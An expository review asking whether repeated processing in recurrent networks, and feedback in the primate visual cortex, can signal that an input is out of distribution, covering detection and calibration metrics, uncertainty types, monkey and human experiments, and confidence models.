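# Can recurrent re-examination let AI systems detect when their inputs are out of distribution?

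## Unfamiliar inputs, uncertainty and a second look

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, along with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The list usually has no entry for "none of these", so the network returns a label, often with high confidence, even for a picture unlike anything in its training data. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives an example in which ResNet-50, a widely used classifier with a thousand labels, was shown a photosphere, the luminous surface of a star. It had no label for photospheres and returned "jellyfish" with 99% confidence. The researchers had kept only pictures that this network misclassified, so the example shows that such errors happen but not how often.

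A person who glimpses something odd usually looks again. Brains process difficult images repeatedly through feedback connections, and some artificial networks run several rounds of processing before they answer. The question is whether this repeated processing gives a usable sign that an input is unfamiliar, and whether a system could use that sign to state accurate confidence and decline to answer when it should.

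### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) describes the detection problem for a network trained on images from a distribution P. The network is then given a mixture of images from P and from another distribution Q, and the task is to decide whether a single image came from P. This is difficult mostly because Q can be any distribution other than P. Distribution shift is the general name for a change between the training data and the data a model receives in use.

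A covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. Noise, blur and fog are other examples. In a semantic shift, new classes appear. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane, so every label it can choose is wrong.

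Research on puzzle-solving networks deals with another kind of shift, in which the rules and symbols of a task stay the same but the instances take more work to solve. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) trained recurrent networks on easy problems and tested them on harder ones. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) trained on mazes of 9 by 9 cells and tested on mazes of 59 by 59. *DART* (2026) counts one instance as harder than another if its shortest solution is longer.

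These cases call for different responses. A good classifier should still label a dog in fog "dog", perhaps with less confidence. A system should refuse to classify the airplane, and it should use more computation on the large maze. A signal that rose equally in all these cases would indicate that something was off, but not which response was needed. The term "out of distribution" (OOD) can also mislead. *COOkeD* (2025) explains that work on OOD detection commonly reserves the term for new classes and counts degraded pictures of known classes as in-distribution, since a classifier should get them right. Published detection scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of shift they cover.

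### Measuring detection, confidence and refusal

A detector gives each input a suspicion score. Its quality is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random out-of-distribution input gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector with the thousand classes of the ImageNet photograph collection as in-distribution. It reached 0.967 against pictures of textures and 0.842 against NINCO, a set of unseen classes that more closely resemble those in ImageNet.

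A working system needs a threshold. With the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed, 61% of the NINCO images also passed, compared with 18% of the textures. A detector can therefore rank images fairly well on average, as the second figure indicates, and still miss most unfamiliar inputs at the threshold used in practice.

Confidence is judged by its calibration, meaning how closely it matches the share of answers that are right. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) gives the usual definition, that about 80% of the predictions a model makes at 80% confidence should be correct. If a network gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence each and nine are right, it is calibrated on those ten. If conditions then change and the network still reports 0.9 each time but gets only five of ten right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A user who sees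 only the confidence cannot detect this gap.

Researchers summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, take the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Real errors can be as large as the invented one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite imagery, found an ECE of 0.400 for one model under cloud cover. The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Fitting the constant on clear images left the error under cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports errors above 0.55, before any correction, for classifiers trained on photographs and then given sketches.

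Hekler and colleagues found that distribution shift does not always worsen calibration. They compared networks on the original ImageNet test set and on ImageNet-V2, a shifted version of it. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.016 to 0.051 on the shifted set for the older networks, but fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. The newer networks had been underconfident on familiar images, and since shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, the two errors partly cancelled. This benefit is easily lost. When the researchers applied temperature scaling to EVA, one of the newer networks, its ECE under the most severe image corruptions was 0.034 higher than without scaling.

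Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person or a safe fallback. It needs two further quantities. Coverage is the share of inputs a system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those it answers. In the notation of *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a model with a risk score $r(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$ answers only when $r(x) \leq \tau$, and its selective risk is

$$R(\tau) = \Pr[\hat{y}(x) \neq y \mid r(x) \leq \tau],$$

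where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the model's answer and $y$ the correct one. A system that receives 1,000 inputs, answers 800 and gets 40 of those wrong has a coverage of 0.8 and a selective risk of 0.05.

Better calibration does little to improve this trade-off between coverage and risk. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that the trade-off depends on how the score ranks inputs. With a perfect ranking, a classifier that is right 80% of the time could answer 80% of its inputs without error. A correction that changes the scores but keeps their order leaves the same inputs ranked last. In their experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking, while scores that used richer features or combined several models did improve the ranking. A signal from re-examination would also have to improve the ranking, for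 example by moving the confidently classified jellyfish closer to the bottom.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

A network that reads handwritten digits can have trouble with a stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7, an example from *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), and also with a picture of a shoe. The stroke is a familiar kind of input with more than one reasonable label, so the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data itself. The shoe is clear, but the network has never learned about shoes, so the uncertainty it should produce is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, give a practical way to tell the two apart. Adding the input to the training set and retraining reduces epistemic uncertainty about that input but leaves aleatoric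 uncertainty unchanged.

A deep ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, offers one way to pull the two apart. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over the labels, and the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

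Here $p$ is the prediction of a single network, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over networks, and $I$, the mutual information, measures how much the networks disagree. Suppose there are two networks and two labels. If both networks give each label a probability of one half, each prediction has one bit of entropy and so does their average, so $I$ is zero. If one network gives the first label a probability of one and the other gives the second label a probability of one, the average prediction has the same confidence and entropy as before, but each network's own prediction has zero entropy, so $I$ is one bit.

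Mukhoti and colleagues trained individual networks on a mixture of ordinary and deliberately ambiguous digits, then gave them pictures of clothing. The entropy of the output was high for ambiguous digits, as it should be, but for clothing it ranged from low to high and varied between networks trained on the same data. A better score measured how densely the training examples filled the region of the network's internal features where the new input landed. This score separated clothing from digits, provided the network's design kept different inputs from collapsing onto the same features.

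The confusion also occurs with ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues compared ImageNet pictures to which several labels apply with pictures of classes the networks had never learned. Scores based on output uncertainty told the two groups apart with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues also argue that even epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detection, because it concerns which label is correct and not where the input came from. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, a model's uncertainty about its own parameters would shrink to nothing, but a picture of an airplane would still be out of distribution. That argument assumes unlimited data, and at realistic data sizes ensembles do fairly well. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on ten classes of small photographs, and the networks' disagreement gave an AUROC of 0.97 against pictures of house numbers and 0.91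 against photographs from a hundred other classes. Still, the argument shows that low disagreement doesn't prove an input is familiar.

Re-examination also has trouble distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. A network might change its answer or take longer to settle because the input is unlike its training data, or because it is a 1 that looks like a 7.

### Loops and layers

A feedforward network computes its output in a single pass through a fixed number of stages. A recurrent network also has connections that carry activity back to earlier units or across to units at the same level, so its state at each time step depends on its state at the step before. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) explains that any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps can be unrolled into a feedforward one. For example, a recurrent network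 with three stages that runs for three time steps can be redrawn with a separate copy of each stage for every step. The loops become forward connections, and the result is a deeper feedforward network in which many connections are exact copies of one another.

A deep enough feedforward network could compute anything a recurrent network computes in ten steps, so no sign of unfamiliarity is unique to recurrent networks. An experiment that compares a recurrent network with a shallower feedforward one therefore does not separate the effect of recurrence from the effect of extra computation.

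Recurrence still has practical advantages. An unrolled network may be too large to build, while a loop reuses the same connections at every step and can run longer on some inputs than on others. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent classifier with a halting rule, which is a rule that decides when repeated processing stops. The classifier stopped once the entropy of its label probabilities fell below a set level. It finished quickly on many images and took more steps on hard ones, and it was about as accurate as comparable feedforward networks that used the same average computation. Loops are also useful for detection because their successive states share one format. An observer can compare each state with the last, or count the steps until the state stops changing, and either quantity might serve as a suspicion score.

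### What a second look can add

Re-examination here means any further processing of the same input after the system could have given a first answer, with the earlier result fed back in. It takes three forms, which differ in what each new round can use.

The simplest form of re-examination repeatedly processes stored features. Bansal and colleagues write such a network as $f(x;m) = h(r^m(p(x)))$. A function $p$ converts the input $x$ into features, a block of layers $r$ processes them $m$ times, and $h$ turns the final features into an answer. The network receives $x$ only once, so later iterations cannot recover information that the features have lost.

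Another form reads the raw input again on every round. Bansal and colleagues call this "recall". If $\phi_k$ stands for the features after round $k$, the update becomes

$$\phi_k = r([\phi_{k-1}, x]),$$

with the original input attached to the current features each time. They trained networks to compute running parities on strings of 32 bits (each output bit records whether the number of ones so far is odd) and tested them on strings of 512 bits. Networks without recall and without a new training routine solved none of the long strings. With both, networks solved more than 97% after about 200 rounds. Recall accounted for most of the difference, since networks that had the new training routine and no recall managed only a handful. In another test the researchers let a network work on one maze and then swapped in the features from a different maze. A network with recall drifted back to the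 solution of the maze in front of it, whereas one without recall has nothing but the swapped features to go on.

The remaining form gathers new evidence by another glance or a closer crop. Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, built a network that samples an image as the eye does, sharply at one point and coarsely around it. The network stores its samples in a spatial memory and selects the next point to sample. *EVA* (2026) describes a similar system and notes that a later glimpse can overturn an earlier label if it adds something the network had not yet sampled. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) announced commercial models that also do this, cropping, zooming and rotating a user's picture as they reason.

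Only this last form can bring in information that the first pass did not have. A theorem known as the data processing inequality covers the other two. If the features $\phi$ are computed from the input $x$ alone, then for any fact $Y$ about the world

$$I(Y;\phi) \leq I(Y;x),$$

so the features carry at most as much information about $Y$ as the input did. Iteration on stored features can preserve information or lose it. A second reading can restore what the features had lost, up to the limit that the input sets. A crop escapes the limit only if it supplies detail that was missing the first time, for instance because the system had shrunk the picture before its first pass. Cropping a picture that the network had already taken in at full resolution amounts to reading it again.

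Yet the inequality assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and real networks have little. A picture of a maze determines its shortest path, but nobody can see that path at a glance. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information relative to what a given class of observers can compute, and shows that computation can increase it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defends a similar view with examples such as pseudorandom numbers. A short program determines these numbers entirely, but they look like pure noise to any observer with limited time and no access to the seed. Further rounds of computation on the same input can therefore extract more of the information it contains.

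How much a second look helps with unfamiliar inputs depends on whether the first pass kept the evidence that distinguishes them. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector that used distances between internal features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats. If the overlap is complete, further iteration on those features cannot separate the two. Rereading the image could, but only if the network has connections that respond to differences between dogs and cats, and training on airplanes, cats and trucks doesn't require such connections.

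### The argument in five premises

The argument for using re-examination as a warning signal combines claims about primates with claims about engineering, and each premise could be wrong for a different reason. The primate claims make the engineering claims more plausible but aren't strictly necessary, since a network might show a useful difference that no brain shows.

1. Primates use recurrent processing when a first pass is not enough. Nobody disputes that the visual cortex is full of feedback connections. But van Bergen and Kriegeskorte acknowledge a rival view, on which a feedforward sweep does the core work of recognition and feedback merely adjusts it. Evidence against the premise would be that animals recognise difficult images just as well when an experimenter disrupts feedback.

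2. That processing runs differently on unfamiliar inputs. The rival explanation is difficulty. If brain activity takes the same course for a strange object as for a familiar one that is blurred, ambiguous or half hidden, then recurrence marks hard images, and unfamiliar ones only where they happen to be hard.

3. Networks can be trained to show the same difference. Against this would stand recurrent networks that settle on a wrong label for an unknown object as quickly and as firmly as on the right label for a known one. The overlap of dogs and cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues is a warning, though it comes from a feedforward network. A subtler failure would be a difference that a feedforward network with the same amount of computation shows equally well, since the loop would then have contributed nothing of its own.

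4. The difference holds for kinds of shift absent from training. Li and colleagues offer a discouraging precedent. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unfamiliar" class. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, and failed on hamsters and mice. A re-examination signal that recognised only the sorts of strangeness it had trained on would fail in the same way, and a test on those same sorts would never reveal it.

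5. A threshold on the difference yields abstention with a known error rate. For familiar data the method exists. *ShiftGuard* (2026) traces it to Geifman and El-Yaniv, who choose a threshold on labelled examples so that a statistical bound limits the selective risk. The bound assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as those examples, and OOD inputs by definition do not. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) draws the theoretical consequence: a guarantee against arbitrary shift requires either assumptions about the shift or a willingness to abstain on some inputs. Abstention makes a guarantee possible in principle, but it does not make every threshold safe. The premise fails if a threshold that keeps errors at 5% on the calibration data lets through many more on a new kind of shift, even where the signal's AUROC looks good.

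## What feedback contributes to recognition and confidence in primates

In monkeys and people, signals from the eye reach the visual cortex at the back of the head and pass forward through a chain of areas called the ventral stream. The chain runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where the pattern of activity across many neurons differs between kinds of object. Connections also run backwards along the chain. According to *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* (2013), an area that receives connections from another almost always sends some back, and neurons within an area also excite and inhibit one another.

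The role of this wiring in recognition is harder to show because recognition is so fast. People and monkeys can identify an object within about 200 milliseconds, and information about its category can take 100 milliseconds to reach the higher visual areas, which leaves little time for feedback loops. Some researchers have therefore proposed that feedback works more slowly and mainly serves learning. The first premise is true only if that proposal is wrong for at least some images.

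### Images that monkeys solve late

Kar and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, looked for images on which feedback ought to matter. They showed 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and chairs, to 88 people and two macaque monkeys. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose which of two objects it had shown. They also tested AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network, on the same choices. The monkeys did much better than the network on 266 "challenge" images and about as well on 149 "control" images. The researchers could see no single property that separated the two groups of images.

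They then recorded from 424 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys. They trained simple classifiers to identify the object from the neural activity in each 10-millisecond slice, and defined an image's solution time as the point when the classifiers first did as well on it as the monkeys. The median solution time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images. Monkeys also took about 12 milliseconds longer to respond to challenge images than to control images, and people took about 25 milliseconds longer.

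The delay is not explained by a slow start, because neurons in IT began responding to both groups of images at practically the same moment. Around 150 milliseconds, they fired 17% more for the challenge images. With contrast, brightness and similar properties equalised across the groups, 24 milliseconds of the delay remained. A delay of 28 milliseconds also appeared when the monkeys viewed the images without a task, so the extra processing seems to start automatically.

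AlexNet's internal activity accounted for about 44% of the explainable variation in IT responses between 90 and 110 milliseconds. Later, when the solutions to many challenge images appeared, it accounted for less than 20%. Feedforward networks with more than twenty layers predicted the late responses better, as did CORnet, a shallow network with loops. This fits the equivalence between loops and layers and suggests that the late response reflects extra computation. In *For better deep neural network vision, just add feedback (loops)* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2019), Kar said that evolution had achieved with recurrent connections what computer vision achieved by stacking layers.

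A delay alone does not prove that loops cause it. In *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, Kar and DiCarlo (2021) used a drug to silence parts of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain that exchanges signals with IT, while monkeys did an object task. IT activity more than 150 milliseconds after the image appeared became less informative about the object, and the monkeys made more errors on the images that normally take longest to solve. Their neural activity and behaviour both became more like those of feedforward models.

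*Evidence that Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Not a Readout*, a conference presentation by Wehrheim and Kar (2026), addresses whether the prefrontal area helps IT or only reads its output. They recorded from both areas in two macaques. Prefrontal activity accounted for about 10% of the variation in IT responses, and for markedly more on late-solved images. When they subtracted the part of the IT response that prefrontal activity could predict, they could identify the object less accurately from what was left, again mostly on late-solved images. This subtraction is statistical, so it is weaker evidence than silencing the area with the drug, but both results suggest that the prefrontal area helps IT. Together they are the best support for the first premise, although silencing a prefrontal area may also disturb attention, and the evidence comes from only a few animals.

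### Hidden objects and interrupted viewing

Researchers have also studied late processing with partly hidden objects. Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Fifteen people saw pictures of objects for 34 milliseconds each. When the whole object was visible, a classifier using the recordings began to distinguish objects at 79 milliseconds and did best at 139. When an occluder hid 60% of the object, those times rose to 123 and 199. With 80% hidden, the classifier failed, although the participants still named the category more often than chance.

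The researchers also trained classifiers on one moment of the recording and tested them on others. For whole objects, classifiers trained at a moment up to the peak worked only close to that moment. A chain of stages would produce this pattern, since each stage represents the object in its own way. For hidden objects, classifiers trained at one moment before the peak also worked at many others, which suggests that loops sustain the activity for a while. This is inferred from simulations of how different architectures behave, and the recordings don't show individual connections.

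Backward masking is the usual way to test whether such late activity matters. The experimenter shows a picture briefly and follows it at once with a meaningless image, the mask. The mask is thought to arrive too late to disrupt the first sweep of activity through the early areas, but in time to disrupt the feedback returning to them. If recognition survives the mask, a single sweep was probably enough. Kar and colleagues varied how long a picture was shown before the mask. With 67 milliseconds of viewing, performance on challenge images fell well below that on control images, and with 267 milliseconds the difference disappeared. In the experiment by Rajaei and colleagues, masks impaired the recognition of hidden objects and had no significant effect on whole ones.

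The method depends on the first sweep and the feedback being cleanly separated in time, and there is reason to doubt that they are. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (2014) notes that feedback can affect the area immediately below in as little as 10 milliseconds, so the two overlap almost from the start, and some feedback will have acted before any mask arrives. The mask may also disrupt the first sweep. In *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* (2018), people watched images in such quick succession that each one masked the one before. At shorter viewing times, the initial response peaked sooner, a sign that the next image had cut it off, but information about the object's category appeared later. The researchers interpret this delay as recurrent activity making up for a weakened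 first signal. That is plausible, but it would mean that a mask both damages the first sweep and prolongs the recurrent processing it is supposed to prevent.

Image difficulty also makes masking results harder to interpret. Hard images take longer to process, with or without loops, so a mask that cuts processing short will impair their recognition more. Masking therefore shows that late processing matters for hard images, but linking that processing to a feedback route requires an intervention like Kar and DiCarlo's.

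### Explaining away the occluder

Suppose a handbag covers most of a boot. The visible parts of the boot make a puzzling shape, but a viewer who has recognised the handbag knows why the rest is missing and can judge the boot by what remains. This is an example of explaining away, where identifying one cause of an observation removes the need to look for others. Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* that recurrent networks learn to do this without special instruction.

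Researchers trained networks of 23 designs on pictures in which one item of clothing or luggage hid between half and three quarters of another. In the main task, a recurrent network named the front item at one time step and the rear item at the next. Almost all these networks recognised the rear item better than identical networks trained to name only the rear item. Training to name both items did not improve recognition of the front item, which was fully visible. In a further test, the researchers paused a network after its first step and replaced its internal state with one from a picture that had the same rear item but a different front item. Recognition of the rear item got worse, while recognition of the front item hardly changed. The network had evidently been using information about the front item to recognise the rear one.

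Loops were a convenient way to do this, but not the only one. Kang and colleagues had some feedforward networks name the front item at an intermediate layer and the rear item at a later one, and these gained a similar advantage over networks that worked in the opposite order. A deep feedforward network also came close to the best recurrent network in overall accuracy. The number of successive operations applied to an input, whether in layers or time steps, predicted accuracy much better than the number of adjustable weights did.

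People behaved as the hypothesis predicts, though the effect was modest. Online participants saw a single object, then one object partly covering another, and had to name the covered one. When the first object was the same as the one in front, they were right 76.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% otherwise, and answered about 40 milliseconds faster. Only 41 of 182 participants passed the checks for attention and minimum response time. The preview might also help because people pay less attention to a front object they have just seen.

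If recurrence is what lets people recognise degraded objects, recurrent networks should resemble people more than feedforward networks do. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) tested this in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* and found no such advantage. They showed 218 people and fifteen networks pictures of eight kinds of object, covered, cluttered or scrambled in sixteen ways. Larger networks did better whether or not they were recurrent. After the analysis controlled for size, recurrence added about one percentage point of accuracy, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Among the recurrent networks, the larger ones made mistakes that were less like people's (a correlation of −0.84 between size and resemblance), and the feedforward networks showed no such decline.

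This is a criticism of the models and does not weaken the findings from monkeys. The researchers tested only fifteen networks and scored each at a single time step, so they could not compare how processing unfolded over time. But one of their results from people shows how hard it is to separate recurrence from difficulty. The kinds of degradation that slowed people most were also the ones where a mask hurt performance most, with a correlation of 0.92. Maniquet and colleagues interpret both effects as signs of recurrent processing, but difficulty alone would produce the same correlation.

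### Known objects and unknown ones

All of these experiments tested the recognition of known objects under difficult conditions, and none tested whether a viewer notices that an object is unknown. The monkeys in the experiment by Kar and colleagues chose between two objects, one of which was always correct. Maniquet and colleagues gave their participants eight response keys, none of which meant "something else". A delay of 30 milliseconds indicates that an image is hard, but these experiments don't show whether a clear picture of an unfamiliar object would cause the same delay, a longer one or none.

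Kar and colleagues also analysed older recordings from two monkeys that had never learned the task. The delay between control and challenge images was 34 milliseconds in these monkeys and 30 in the trained ones. The untrained monkeys presumably had little experience with objects such as elephants and aeroplanes, so extra experience with the objects seems to make little difference to the delay. But the control and challenge images show the same objects, so if unfamiliarity slowed the processing of both groups equally, the delay between them would stay the same.

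In their work on explaining away, Kang and colleagues note that an unusual collection of features could come from a familiar object behind an occluder or from an unfamiliar object. Recognising the occluder makes the second explanation less necessary. Their training pictures never included unfamiliar objects, because both items in each picture came from the same four classes. A network trained this way learns to interpret strange features as signs of a familiar object. This is appropriate for a half-hidden boot, but it could cause errors when the half-hidden object is of a new kind, because the occluder explains only some of the strangeness and the network may attribute the rest to it too.

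The same concern applies to how recurrent processing changes internal activity. Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021), in *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, found that over successive time steps their networks' representation of a hidden object moved towards that of the same object in full view. Kang and colleagues found the same in a more detailed model of the visual system. When the object is known, this movement helps correct for the occlusion. Neither group tested how the representation of an unknown object changes. If it also moves towards the nearest known class, further processing would make the object look more familiar than it did at first.

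A direct test of the second premise would vary familiarity and difficulty separately. It would compare clear and degraded pictures of known and unknown objects, using a measure of difficulty that does not depend on naming the object. The premise would have support if late activity differed between known and unknown objects that were equally hard to see. Theories such as predictive coding and adaptive resonance theory predict a distinct response when the input to a brain area does not match the prediction carried by feedback, but the experiments described here did not manipulate that match.

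### Why slow decisions carry low confidence

Primates can also report how confident they are, through words, ratings or bets. If this confidence comes from the same extended processing that produces the decision, it might already provide the kind of warning that the second premise requires.

Most explanations start from the gradual accumulation of evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, which Subramanian, Price and colleagues (2025) describe in *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, a decision is a random walk between boundaries. For a choice between two answers, a running total starts at zero. Each moment adds a little evidence, which on average favours the correct answer but fluctuates. The decision falls when the total reaches a bound at $+a$ for the correct answer or $-a$ for the wrong one. If the average rate of evidence is $v$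 and the size of the fluctuations is $s$, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2va/s^2}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{s^2}\right).$$

With $a$ and $s$ set to 1, strong evidence ($v = 2$) leads to the right answer 98% of the time and takes 0.48 units of time on average. Weak evidence ($v = 0.5$) leads to the right answer 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units on average. A higher bound makes decisions slower and more accurate, which is how the model accounts for people's ability to trade speed for accuracy.

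A slow decision deserves less confidence when the strength of the evidence varies from trial to trial and the observer does not know how strong it is on a given trial. If the strength stays the same, slow decisions in this simple model are exactly as accurate as fast ones. Suppose half of all trials have the strong evidence above and half the weak. A decision that takes only 0.25 units probably came from strong evidence and has a 90% chance of being right. A decision that takes 1.5 units probably came from weak evidence, and the chance falls to 77%. An observer who has experienced this mixture can use elapsed time as a clue to accuracy.

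How well decision time indicates accuracy depends on the mixture of cases it was learned from. Someone who knows horses but has never seen an okapi may collect strong evidence for "horse" when shown one and reach the decision bound at once. Their confidence is then high, because their fast decisions have usually been right. An unfamiliar object would slow the decision only if it gave weak or conflicting evidence about the known answers, and it would then be hard to tell from a familiar object in fog.

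The activity of neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region towards the back of the brain, resembles such a running total, but it is less clear whether the area is essential to the decision. According to *Deficits in decision making*, electrically stimulating LIP slightly biased monkeys' choices, but silencing it gave inconsistent results.

Monkeys can also act on their uncertainty. *Nonlinear neural network dynamics accounts for human confidence in a sequence of perceptual decisions* (Berlemont, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Kiani and Shadlen in which monkeys earned a reward for each correct discrimination. On half the trials, they could instead take a smaller but certain reward, and they did so more often when they were less sure. This is abstention in the sense used for classifiers, and it shows that a primate can base a refusal on a graded internal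 signal. However, one of two known answers was always right, so the monkeys were uncertain only about which one.

### What people's confidence measures

Berlemont and colleagues asked whether a small recurrent network could account for confidence as well as choice. Their model has two pools of neurons, one for each answer. Each pool excites itself and inhibits the other, so a small lead tends to grow until one pool dominates. The resting patterns of such a system are called attractors because nearby activity moves towards them. The network makes its choice when one pool's activity crosses a threshold. The researchers took confidence to depend on the gap between the two pools' activity at that moment, so confidence is higher when the losing pool is less active.

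Six people judged whether a striped pattern leaned clockwise or anticlockwise and rated their confidence from 0 to 9. The researchers fitted the model to each person's average response time and accuracy, then matched the spread of gaps in the model to the spread of that person's ratings. The model reproduced how each person's response times fell and accuracy rose with reported confidence, even though the shape of these relationships differed from person to person. It also reproduced an effect it had not been fitted to, which is that people answered faster after a trial on which they had felt confident. The model did this because its activity had not fully died down before the next pattern appeared. The evidence is limited to six participants and a task with two possible answers, but it shows that a recurrent network can produce a human-like confidence signal without a separate system to monitor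 it.

When a task has more than two possible answers, there are many ways to turn evidence into confidence. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared seven of them. Sixty people identified noisy handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers modelled the participants with RTNet, which processes an image repeatedly with slightly different random weights each time and adds up the results until one digit's total reaches a threshold. RTNet has no feedback into its visual layers, so only the running totals carry over from one pass to the next.

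The rule that best fitted people's confidence ratings was the difference in raw evidence between the top two digits. It fitted better than the confidence measure normally used in neural networks, which takes every option into account, and its largest advantage was over the theory that people report their probability of being right. However, it predicted that people would be more confident when told to be accurate than when told to be fast (3.58 against 3.16 on the four-point scale), but their ratings hardly changed (3.33 against 3.31). The other six rules also wrongly predicted a rise. Shekhar and colleagues note that earlier experiments did find one, so this group of participants may have been unusual.

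The difference between the top two options measures how far the best answer is ahead of the next, but not how well the best answer fits the input, which matters when the input is unfamiliar. For example, a scribble might look a little like a 3 and like nothing else. Each pass would add a small amount of evidence for the 3 and almost none for the other digits. The total for 3 would reach the threshold slowly, but the other totals would still be far behind, so the rule would give high confidence. The sign of a problem would be the large number of passes. If people compute confidence this way, their confidence leaves out information about unfamiliarity that their response times might retain.

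### Reaction times from a recurrent network

Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, devised a measure that combines time and uncertainty. They trained a recurrent network to report the amount of evidence it has for each answer in place of a simple probability. In the standard form of this method, if the network has evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ answers, its uncertainty is

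$$\varepsilon = \frac{K}{\sum_{k}(e_k + 1)}.$$

With no evidence at all the uncertainty is 1, and it falls as evidence for any answer builds up. The researchers follow this value as the network runs and take the area under the curve,

$$\xi = \int_0^T \varepsilon(t)\,dt,$$

which for a network that runs in discrete steps amounts to adding up the uncertainty at each one. Take an image on which uncertainty stays at 1 for five steps and then drops to 0.1 for the remaining 35. The sum is 8.5. If the drop comes only after 30 steps, the sum is 31, though the final uncertainty is the same. The measure therefore records how long the network took to become sure, which its last output does not show.

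The network was never trained on human response times, but the measure correlated with them to some degree. The correlation was 0.31 both when the network had to judge whether two dots lay on the same object and when it had to predict where a ball would land after bouncing off a set of planks. When it sorted photographs into natural and man-made scenes, the correlation was real but slight, at 0.19. In mazes, the measure was compared instead with the length of the path between two points, since longer paths are known to slow people down, and the correlation was 0.84. The maze result makes sense because the network's activity spread gradually along the corridors.

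Recurrent models did less well in a later comparison. Subramanian and colleagues had 148 people sort photographs into sixteen categories and respond at a beep, which came between half a second and one and a half seconds after the picture appeared. Accuracy rose with the time allowed. The researchers compared this rise with that of four networks that can answer after varying amounts of computation, and the recurrent network matched people worst. Both the network and the test differed from those of Goetschalckx and colleagues, so the two results do not contradict each other, but the later one shows that time steps alone do not make a network's timing human.

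The measure is attractive as a possible warning signal because its uncertainty depends on the total amount of evidence, which the gap between the top two answers ignores. The scribble that resembles only a 3, and only weakly, would leave uncertainty high for a long time. In principle, the formula also separates the two kinds of uncertainty, since $\varepsilon$ falls when there is plenty of evidence for two rival answers and stays high when there is little evidence for any answer. But when Goetschalckx and colleagues gave the trained network pictures that they had made ambiguous by hiding part of an object, uncertainty often stayed high to the end. A high total might thus mean a long maze, an ambiguous outline or, possibly, an unfamiliar image, and the number alone would not be enough to tell which.

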